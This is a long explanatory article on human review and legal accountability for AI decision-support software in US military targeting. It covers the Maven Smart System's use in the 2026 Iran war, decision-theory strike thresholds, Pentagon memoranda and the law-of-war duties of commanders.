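# Human review and accountability for AI used in military targeting and intelligence

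## What does AI do in targeting and intelligence, and where do people check it?

In military targeting, an armed force decides what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Military intelligence supplies most of the information behind those decisions, from satellite pictures and drone video to intercepted calls and radar signals. Since 2017 the United States has used artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of both kinds of work, mostly to sort data that analysts have no time to look at and to propose targets. Its officials say a person still makes the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee during the 2026 war with Iran that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions, according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

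The value of that assurance depends on human review, in which a person checks an AI output before anyone relies on it and has the power to reject it. This review can happen at many points between the collection of sensor data and the strike, and the people at each point see different information.

### One building, from sensor data to damage assessment

Take an invented warehouse beside a railway line, in a country at war. It may hold rockets, or it may hold flour.

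The sequence starts with sensor data. Satellites photograph the warehouse, a drone films it, and antennas pick up signals from the phones of the people who work there. AI is used because sensors collect more data than people can go through. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its pictures. Software merges the feeds on one map. The people who maintain the feeds and databases can check whether a sensor works and how old an entry is. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that AI, like humans, is only as good as the data it can draw on.

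The next step is detection, in which a computer-vision model, software that has learned from labeled pictures to recognize objects, marks trucks arriving at night with a yellow box on the screen. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. This is probably the easiest check in the sequence, because the analyst only has to decide whether the object is a truck, and the evidence is on the screen.

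Identification is harder, because someone has to decide what the warehouse is for and who uses it, and no picture shows that directly. AI can translate intercepted messages, connect phones to names, and score how closely a person's contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional strike narrated by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, an analyst gets a text message in an unfamiliar dialect when no translator is free, and then has three minutes to review the evidence against the man who sent it. The analyst skips part of the file and accepts the machine's rating. A campaign group's story can't show how often this happens, but the weakness it describes is plausible. Calling the warehouse a "rocket store" is an inference from many small outputs, and someone who knows the language or has a second source needs to check each one.

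If the inference stands, the warehouse becomes a target nomination, a proposal to consider a person, building or object for attack. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes software that can attach coordinates to nominations, sort them into categories such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by strategic importance. Intelligence and targeting officers can open the file behind the nomination, check the site against the list of places the force must not strike, and ask why the software ranked it where it did.

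To help choose a weapon, software can propose aircraft and compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Guardian report that the American system also takes into account which weapons are in stock and how well they have worked on comparable targets. According to the same report, the software makes an automated assessment of whether the strike has a legal basis. Planners can check whether the weapon suits the building, partly because a larger bomb can also hit nearby houses. A lawyer needs to review the legal evaluation.

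A commander decides whether to approve the target. The law of armed conflict makes commanders responsible for keeping civilian casualties as low as feasible, whatever technology they use. Judge advocates, who are military lawyers serving in the commands, advise them. By this stage AI may have helped produce almost everything in the file: the label identifying the truck, the translation, the target's rank, the recommended aircraft. The commander can reject the nomination, send it back or ask for another look at the site.

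In the strike, a crew or operator releases the weapon. The remaining check is whether the scene has changed since the last picture, for example because people have arrived. Someone watching live video may still be able to call off the attack.

The next step is damage assessment, where AI can help to read the new images. Klare writes that the American system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Analysts can check whether the warehouse roof fell in, but they should also ask whether the warehouse held rockets, which the damage alone may not show. If nobody asks, a wrong identification goes into the record as a success and may inform the next target list.

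If the warehouse held flour, the force has treated a civilian object as a lawful target, which is a false positive. A false negative is the failure to identify a real military target or threat, for example, when the warehouse is full of rockets but the vision model never flags it or an analyst dismisses it as a grain depot. The approving commander can stop only false positives, because only nominated targets reach the commander for review.

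### Software that advises and weapons that select

All the software in the warehouse example is decision support, meaning it gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Developers have since moved from writing rules by hand toward training models on large amounts of data.

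An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An example would be a drone that circles above the railway and dives at whatever its onboard model classifies as a rocket launcher. The same vision model could run in the analyst's software, where a person can review its label before a strike. With the drone, people have to do their checking before launch, by testing it and by limiting where and for how long it flies. This difference illustrates Wood and colleagues' warning that a criticism of one type of military AI will not always transfer to another. US policy on weapons with autonomous functions, Directive 3000.09, calls for designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

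Most of the current argument about review concerns decision support, which the US military has used on a large scale. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic is a partial exception, because it was partly about fully autonomous weapons. The official assurance that a person makes the decision settles least for decision support, since a person decides by definition when software only recommends. Critics doubt that this person, short of time and with a screen full of machine output, does much more than agree. The law gives these critics little support because, as Lyngaas reports, it makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the targeting sequence.

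The line between the categories could also move. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defense official on the Maven Smart System, the main American platform. (CJADC2 is a plan to connect the military's sensors, weapons and commanders.) The official contrasted a platform that comes up with targets for humans to review with one on which the military does its targeting directly, and called the possible shift "a big deal".

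### Review before fielding, at the decision and afterwards

Most of the checks on the warehouse happened while someone was deciding what to do about it. People can also review the software long before that decision, and can review the strike long afterward.

Before an armed force fields a system, engineers can test it on cases with known answers, and lawyers can review whether its use would be lawful. The engineers' tests might show that the vision model mistakes one civilian truck in fifty for a launcher (an invented figure), but they can't show whether it has made that mistake about a particular truck during an operation.

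The Maven Smart System was already in wide use when the Pentagon moved to make it a formal program. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in March 2026 that the change would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). By then the war with Iran had begun, and every US combatant command already used the platform, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported. Army units had tried Maven in exercises for years, so this timing does not show that it was used in war untested. But Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that formal training was missing because Maven had not been a formal program.

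Review at the decision means the commander's approval and the checks by analysts and lawyers that inform it. Officials mean this review when they say that humans decide. It is the only chance to examine a particular target at a particular time while a person can still stop the strike.

After a strike, investigators can reconstruct what happened. The Pentagon's investigation of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is one such inquiry. Corn would have investigators ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. To answer that, they need an audit trail that shows what the system produced, what the reviewer saw and what the commander decided. Auditors can use the same records without waiting for a known disaster. They can sample ordinary strikes, including ones that drew no complaint, and nominations that reviewers turned down, to look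 for mistakes that might otherwise never be discovered.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software detect and track objects in surveillance footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it soon afterwards and has remained the main industry partner. CSIS distinguishes "Maven", the wider program that includes the object-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which people see the results and act on them. News reports often confuse the two.

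US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the platform data from 179 sources in 2024. A user can pick a detection on the map, move it into a targeting workflow, compare aircraft, order the strike and watch its effects without switching systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a March 2026 demonstration that this work used to require eight or nine systems. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Newsmax as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

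In late 2024, Maven began using Anthropic's Claude, a language model (software that reads and writes text), alongside its vision models. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude with other companies' models. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven is a source for CSIS, that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of Maven, credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

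CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence is mostly about output. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. This is good evidence of speed, but CSIS doesn't give the error rate it would need to support the claim about judgment.

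On March 9, 2026, Feinberg ordered the department to make the platform a program of record by the end of September. That status secures a dedicated line in the defense budget, and the geospatial agency's part of Maven gained it in 2023. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), published in late November, mentions the order but not its completion. Pentagon spokespersons also declined to confirm to Vincent who directs the program, which is now in the renamed Super Intelligence Office.

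The Maven Smart System has still spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every level of the covered commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The platform also carries troop records and supply data, so many of these users presumably never work on targeting.

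### The scale of its use in the Iran war

The American air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Most of what is known about the software's role comes from the Washington Post, which based its account on three unnamed people familiar with the system, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two of the Post's sources, in a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), said that Maven, with Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning for a possible strike.

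The later figures come from named officials. Klare reports an April 8 White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to Harper, Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped the military strike those targets. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command before the war, said the system he built there could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more.

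These are counts of targets that US forces struck. They do not include how many targets the software nominated or how many of those nominations reviewers rejected, and "helped" could mean anything from proposing a target to displaying it on a shared map. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that AI was not running the war, although people who watched Stanley's demonstration came away thinking it was.

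The pace of the strikes also doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many officers work in parallel, and if the Post's sources are right, some of the targets were nominated during planning before the war, when reviewers may have had days for each file. They would have had less time for targets found after the fighting started, but none of these officials said how much.

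## How should the cost of a mistake set the standard of review?

Reviewers can usually ask for another look at a target, so an armed force has to decide how sure they need to be. A standard rule from decision theory sets a minimum probability based on how bad each of the two kinds of mistake would be. Doctors have used it for decades. *The threshold model revisited* traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating.

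### The break-even probability

The warehouse beside the railway line holds either rockets or flour. Let p be the probability that it holds rockets and is a genuine target. Let W be the loss from a wrong strike (on flour) and M the loss from a missed target (rockets left alone). Both losses can include deaths, lost military advantage and anything else the force cares about. Assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

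If the commander strikes, the expected cost is (1 − p)W, because the strike is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the commander holds back, the expected cost is pM. Striking is the better choice when (1 − p)W is less than pM. Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), and so:

p > W / (W + M)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two harms, as some invented figures show. If a wrong strike is exactly as bad as a missed target (W = M), the commander should strike when the target is more than 50% likely to be genuine. If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad (W = 19M), the threshold rises to 95%. For an online shop deciding whether to show someone an advertisement, the threshold can be much lower. If the shop loses a tenth as much by annoying an uninterested person as by missing a buyer (W = 0.1M), it should show the advertisement to anyone with more than about a 9% chance of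 buying.

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the same formula for software that sorts records into two classes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes doctors who reach similar answers by intuition. They may treat for malaria when it isn't very probable, because the disease kills quickly, but they want to be nearly 100% sure before starting chemotherapy.

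A commander's third choice is to find out more. Pauker and Kassirer added this option to their model. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a usable test splits the single threshold in two, and that between the two the doctor does best to run the test before deciding.

The same arithmetic works for the warehouse, again with W = 19M. Suppose the chance of rockets, based on the file, is 97%, which clears the 95% threshold. Striking at once has an expected loss of 0.03 × 19M, or 0.57M. Suppose the commander can instead keep a drone overhead for another day and strike only if it confirms the target. The drone confirms a real rocket store 90% of the time and wrongly confirms a flour store 5% of the time. The expected loss is then 0.97 × 0.1 × M from missed rockets plus 0.03 × 0.05 × 19M from wrong strikes, or about 0.13M in total. Waiting is much better,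 even though the file had already cleared the threshold, unless the chance that the enemy will move or fire the rockets during that day is about one half or more.

So the formula sets a minimum for striking, and how much review a target deserves depends on the cost of waiting as well.

### Scores, base rates and long lists

The rule needs a real probability, and targeting software may not supply one. A model can rank a thousand buildings from most to least suspicious without being right about how likely any of them is to be a target. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on business decisions, points out that the formula requires calibrated probabilities, not just scores that rank cases. If a model is calibrated, about 95% of the buildings it rates at 95% turn out to be genuine targets. A reviewer who sees "0.95" on the screen needs to know whether anyone has checked the model's calibration.

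Calibration can also fail when an armed force uses the software in a new area. Suppose a vision model flags 90% of real rocket stores and 5% of ordinary warehouses. In a border district where half the warehouses hold rockets, a flagged warehouse has about a 95% chance of holding them. In a city where one warehouse in twenty holds rockets, the chance is about 49%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that the user of a calibrated classifier knows how to adjust the threshold when the mix of cases or the ratio of costs changes. The mix probably also changes as a war goes on, because an armed force strikes the obvious sites first and the remaining candidates are more doubtful.

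Even when each target is very likely to be genuine, a long list can contain many errors. If 2% of 1,000 nominations are misidentified, again an invented figure, the list contains 20 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 10, though the real catch rate has to be measured by experiment. At the average pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, a force would strike everything left on the list within three days, including those 10 errors, even though a person had checked every target. Each nomination was 98% likely to be genuine before review, which is above the 95% threshold. If the force had judged a wrong strike to be 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold would be 99%, and the list would fail even after review, since 980 genuine targets out of 990 is 98.99%.

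### Why targeting errors cost more than the formula counts

Unlike a shop's choice of advertisement, a death cannot be reversed, and this affects more than the size of W. It also gives a commander a reason to wait when the two options look close. A commander who holds back today can usually strike tomorrow with better information, whereas one who strikes today cannot call off the attack after learning that the warehouse held flour.

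The people in the warehouse also can't object. Someone who is refused a loan can often complain and produce a payslip. The warehouse keeper knows better than any analyst what is in the sacks, but doesn't know the file exists, so the reviewer has to decide without the keeper's evidence.

The enemy is also trying to make p wrong. It can put up decoys, park launchers beside grain stores or move rockets in flour trucks. A model that performs well on test pictures in which nobody was hiding anything will do worse against these tactics, and its errors can lead to wrong strikes as well as missed targets.

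After a strike, a military force often never learns whether it was right about the target. A shop finds out within minutes whether a customer bought anything, but engineers who never learn what a targeted warehouse held can't calibrate the software or measure its error rate. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, gives an example of how targeting staff do learn. After American forces mistakenly struck a target in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. The article warns that this kind of lesson would be impossible if software nominated targets in a way nobody could trace.

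Errors also come in groups, and a second check is worth much less when it relies on the same source as the first. If the 20 mistakes in the list of 1,000 are unrelated, a careful reviewer has 20 separate chances to notice something odd. But they might all come from one old database that still lists 20 former barracks as military. If the reviewer checks nominations against that database, all 20 will look right, and a reviewer who catches half of all errors on average will catch none of them.

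A correct strike can also have costs, which the calculation so far assumes are zero. Bombing real rockets can kill the family next door. The *War on the Rocks* article describes a lawful strike on an enemy commander that would almost certainly wreck secret ceasefire talks. According to the article, British doctrine has a legal adviser answer whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser answer whether it should. If a correct strike costs C, the threshold becomes W/(W + M − C). With W = 19M and C at half of M, it rises from 95% to about 97%. Once C is as large as M, no degree of certainty about the target justifies the strike.

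### The objection that commanders may not price lives

A military lawyer might object to using the formula at all. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians, however large the expected benefits, but the formula has no such limit. If the rockets threaten something valuable enough, M grows until the threshold falls to 30% or 10%, and the formula then favors bombing a building that probably holds flour.

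The objection is sound, but the law doesn't require certainty either. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, accept that forces may sometimes attack despite some doubt. They reject the common idea that the law sets one fixed threshold of certainty, partly because forces don't choose targets that way. If they are right, someone still has to judge how much doubt is tolerable for a given target, and it would be strange to do so without considering the consequences of a mistake.

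When commanders estimate the harm to people near a genuine target, the law requires them to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. This still leaves hard cases, and Just Security, an online law forum, asks what a commander should do when the expected losses are neither clearly excessive nor clearly acceptable.

The formula is safest when used only to raise the standard of review above the legal minimum, in cases where a mistake would have serious consequences. A target's high value can't justify a standard below that minimum.

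### The case for speed

Delay kills people too. If the warehouse does hold rockets and the reviewer asks for another day, the enemy may fire them that night at a town or a barracks. M therefore includes dead civilians and soldiers, just as W does. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody may ever connect a rocket attack with a nomination that waited in a queue, whereas investigators can trace a wrong strike to the officer who approved it. A force that cared only about avoiding wrong strikes would never strike, which would leave the people it exists to protect exposed to attack.

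Speed also matters when an opponent is getting faster. John Boyd, an Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and Lyngaas writes that whoever completes it fastest has an advantage. If the enemy shortens its loop with AI, a force that doesn't may lose soldiers it could have saved. The *War on the Rocks* article accepts that armies need to match their adversaries but calls the argument incomplete, because restraint helps hold Western alliances together. The time AI saves can also go to review. If software does an hour of sorting in a minute, the force can spend some of the other 59 minutes on checking.

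Drone incursions over American bases are some evidence for this argument. A military spokesperson counted 230 incursions over installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the following year (Breaking Defense, 2026). An inspector general found that "a large percentage of installations" had no operational approval to use counter-drone systems (DefenseScoop, 2026). A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, didn't dispute the findings but said that some of the information was 18 months old. Most of the incursions may have been harmless, but a base without approval is also unprotected against harmful ones.

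### The January 2026 AI strategy memorandum

In its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) told commanders and senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which AI researchers normally use to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend.

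Hegseth wanted officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". He asked for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. His policy lists certification and test and evaluation alongside "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". It applies to targeting, since one of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, covers decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

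In the formula's terms, Hegseth was asserting that M is larger than W, but the memorandum gives no estimate of either. It also applies the same conclusion to very different software. That conclusion may well be right for an assistant that helps three million employees with paperwork, because most mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them. Applying it to a program that nominates buildings for attack requires a separate argument.

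Hegseth ordered measures of "mission impact" alongside usage and deployment speed, but he didn't ask for an error rate, which a commander would need to compare the risks. Inkstick, a magazine critical of the strategy, concluded that the Pentagon now measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because mission impact could include accuracy.

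Cutting short the testing before fielding is also a poor way to save time. If engineers reduce misidentification from 2% to 1%, they remove 10 errors from every 1,000 nominations, as many as a reviewer who catches half of the original 20, without slowing decisions in the field. Corn, the former Joint Chiefs lawyer, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast a force chooses to "run with scissors", or whether it can accept the consequences of not doing so, and he sees the present approach as a sprint.

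### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth applied similar reasoning to the approval of counter-drone systems in a memorandum dated September 28, 2026. The memorandum requires officials who review and approve requests to treat delay as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Hegseth wrote that the department would not let self-imposed restrictions delay its defense against drones.

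A Pentagon release reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer describes the rules for approvals and reviews. If an official hasn't acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. Legal reviews of weapons should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk, officials should grant interim or conditional approval.

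In *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), Vincent reports that the corrected copy, dated November 5, kept the emphasis on delay. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401. Under the changes she describes, completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel named in the earlier version.

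ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, as the formula recommends. This is a good idea, because the harm from waiting usually goes unrecorded, and an official who has to write it down may decide better. But an official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to a task force whose job is to get the systems fielded, and the release describes no matching duty for an official who approves. This gives officials who are unsure about a system a reason to approve it.

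The memorandum also covers less than its language suggests. It speeds up permission to field equipment, but the release says it leaves the rules on operational use unchanged. Those rules include a separate December 2025 policy that gives commanders on the ground discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. The memorandum is therefore evidence of how the Pentagon weighs delay when it approves a weapon, but it doesn't direct anyone to spend less time deciding whether a particular object is a threat.

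### An incoming missile and a fixed building

The argument from speed is strongest for a ship with a missile coming toward it. The crew may have only seconds to respond, and M, the loss if they don't fire at a real missile, is their lives. Taking another look is nearly as bad as not firing, because by then it is too late to act. If the radar track turns out to be a flock of birds, W, the loss from firing by mistake, is one interceptor. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for firing, perhaps as low as the one for the advertisement, and to let a machine fire without human approval.

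But this holds only while W is small. If airliners use the same airspace, a false positive could kill hundreds of people, so the threshold must rise steeply. The *War on the Rocks* article points out that automated air defenses work in a narrow range of conditions, using parameters that a person sets in advance. The person does this review before the missile appears, when there is time to ask what else might be flying there.

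Most of this is reversed for a planned strike on a fixed building. The building cannot move, another day of surveillance often does little harm, and W is the death of the people inside. Just Security examines such a case from the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIL), when the American-led coalition struck the Razzo family's homes. Nothing in the coalition's report suggested that more surveillance was unfeasible, that coalition forces were in danger or that fighters were about to escape. If none of these was the case, waiting would have done almost no harm, and the argument from speed does not support acting on the limited information the coalition had.

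How long the commander can wait to decide on the warehouse depends on what is happening there. If there are no trucks in the yard, the commander can wait another day. If a crew is loading a launcher outside, the chance that the rockets will be gone or fired by tomorrow may exceed the one-half threshold calculated earlier. If it does, the commander should decide using the evidence already in the file. A claim of urgency is a factual claim, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind it.

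Software could help with the urgent cases. The *War on the Rocks* article proposes a second AI that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds while the first is still working. But the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

Many targets, such as the Iranian ones that the software reportedly suggested before the war, are not urgent when someone first nominates them. Commanders may have had good reasons to hit many of the Iranian targets in the first hours of the war, before Iran could move or use its weapons, but the checking could have started when the software first listed each target.

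## What must the person who approves a strike check?

The law of armed conflict lists what a commander must establish before a strike, though it sets no numerical threshold. The fullest list is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. American forces instead follow customary law (rules that states treat as binding whether or not they have joined a treaty), the treaties the United States has ratified, and Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts most of the protocol's targeting duties, sometimes in weaker language.

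### Five duties, applied to the warehouse

| Duty in Protocol I | Question about the warehouse | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 51 and 52) | Does it contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and would destroying it bring a definite military advantage? | Accepts the rule, but counts some property that sustains the enemy's war effort, such as oil it sells |
| Doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | If doubt remains, has the force treated the building and its workers as civilian? | Long denied that this was customary law; since 2023 the manual has told commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective |
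| Verification (Article 57) | Has the force done everything feasible to confirm what the building is? | Accepts a duty to take feasible precautions |
| Proportionality (Articles 51 and 57) | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage? | Accepts the rule |
| Cancellation (Article 57) | Has anything come to light that makes the attack unlawful? | Treats calling off an attack as one of the feasible precautions |

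A model's label of "rocket store" for the warehouse settles at most half of the question about distinction, and only for the date of the pictures. If the rockets left last week, the building may be an ordinary warehouse again. A model's output settles even less about a person. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which a score based on phone contacts doesn't measure. Someone who repairs phones for half the town will have many fighters among his contacts, even if he takes no part in the fighting.

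The presumption of civilian status is limited. For objects, it covers only those normally put to civilian use, such as houses and schools, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers a warehouse. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect friendly troops. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to reject a target just because they can imagine an innocent explanation. But the presumption still requires positive evidence of military use, even if the warehouse isn't on the no-strike list and the software found no sign of civilians. An empty field on a screen could mean that an analyst searched and found nothing, or that nobody searched.

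To judge proportionality, the approver needs to know how many civilians the staff expect the strike to kill and how they reached that estimate. Software can help with the estimate by counting people who enter the target area or modeling the blast. Whether those deaths would be excessive is a value judgment that software can't settle, and Lyngaas reports that experts think armed forces should never leave that judgment to a machine.

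The duty to cancel an attack continues after approval and extends to the crew. An attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but the protocol doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. Suppose the vision model counts 40 people walking into the warehouse an hour after the commander approved the strike, and nobody opens the alert. A force that has built such an alert should at least ensure that someone who can stop the attack sees it.

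### What "feasible" means when software does the searching

Treaties that the United States has joined define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. So the duty to verify requires a force to use the means it has, and an army with satellites, drones and translation software has to do more than one with only a pair of binoculars.

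A check also needs to be able to reveal the mistake. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. Staff checked the target against databases of places to avoid, but the databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Repeating the query, however quickly, would not have revealed the error, but anyone who had recently visited the embassy could have corrected it.

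AI changes what is feasible in two ways. It makes some checks so quick that skipping them is hard to excuse. If software can search three years of pictures of the warehouse in a minute and find the days when families queued outside for flour, a commander who has the software but uses it only to find targets has probably not done everything feasible. AI also produces more targets, which leaves reviewers less time for each one. If a force has ten reviewers, each working twelve hours a day, and one of them looks at each target, they can spend about 21 minutes per target when there are 340 a day, but only about seven when there are 1,000.

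A military lawyer could argue that more checking wasn't feasible, because feasibility depends partly on military circumstances. That argument is weaker for fixed buildings, where the force usually chose the pace itself and could have hired more reviewers or attacked fewer targets each day. Article 57 places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it arguably also covers the officers who decide how many reviewers to employ. No court seems to have ruled on whether a queue created by software can excuse a missing check.

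### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander by what was known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton destruction in northern Norway. He had devastated the region because he feared a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges accepted that the situation, as it appeared to him, could justify his decision even if he was wrong.

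This protects an honest mistake, but only if the attacker made reasonable use of the available information. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia added that condition in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, when it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's place would have expected. A commander who approves a strike on the warehouse without opening the file therefore can't rely on not knowing what the file contained.

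A reasonable commander doesn't have to redo the analysts' work. Commanders have always relied on their staff, and a general who personally translated every intercepted message would never command anything. But the commander can question an analyst and knows roughly how often that analyst has been right. With a model, test results have to supply this knowledge, and they need to come from conditions like the present ones. Lyngaas adds that the commander or the commander's advisers have to know where the intelligence came from, whether or not AI sorted it. For the warehouse that means asking how old the database entry is, whether a person checked the translation, and whether the second source is really separate from the first. If no one on the staff can answer, the commander has little basis for calling the reliance reasonable. (Who is liable after an unlawful strike is a separate question.)

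### Does target-recommending software need a weapons review?

Some of this checking can happen before a war. Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by Article 36, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed.

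Whether the article covers decision-support software is disputed. The phrase "means or method" is wider than "weapon", and a force that attacks targets from a machine-made list is arguably using a new method. If the software can't tell a grain store from an arms depot, strikes that rely on it may be unlawful for the same reason as strikes with a missile that can't be aimed. On the other hand, a recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it. Almost any software would pass a review that assumed the person would catch its errors, and lawyers who had to review every map and database would have little time left to review weapons.

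A workable test for whether a tool needs a legal review would be whether anyone can independently check its output before the strike. The crew can usually check a map by comparing it with the ground. Often nobody can check a ranking produced from thousands of intercepted calls, so the tool that produces it should get a legal review, whatever the buyer calls it.

In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, Dorsey, Schwarz and three colleagues call for Article 36 reviews adapted to autonomous weapons and AI-enabled systems. They describe decision support as "understudied, under-addressed and unregulated". "Unregulated" is too strong, because the five duties apply to commanders whether or not they use software. But no treaty rule deals with the software itself.

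Under Hegseth's September counter-drone memorandum, the Pentagon will not require extensive legal review of non-weapon systems such as passive sensors, according to ExecutiveGov. Lighter review is sensible for a microphone, but it is harder to defend when the sensor's software identifies which object in the sky is hostile, since the operator may have no other information to judge by.

Updates also make review difficult. A rifle stays the same after it passes review, but engineers retrain vision models and replace one language model with another. Reviewers would have to either keep pace with the 30-day target in Hegseth's January strategy or define in advance which changes are large enough to need a new review.

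### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is largely a safety policy for engineers and the officials who supervise them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its original aim, "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The possible causes it lists include coding errors, enemy hacking and failures of communication between people and machines. The directive does not ban weapons that fire without human approval or require a human "in the loop", though people often describe it in those terms.

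Neither version explains what its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that tracks weapons policy, pointed out after the 2023 revision. The US government has said this is deliberate. In a 2018 paper, it explained that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment in this sense means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with care and in line with the law of war, but they need not control it manually.

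Much of the practical effect comes from the more specific requirements. Operators must have training and an interface they can readily understand. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. If its behavior changes, for example through machine learning, it must go through testing again.

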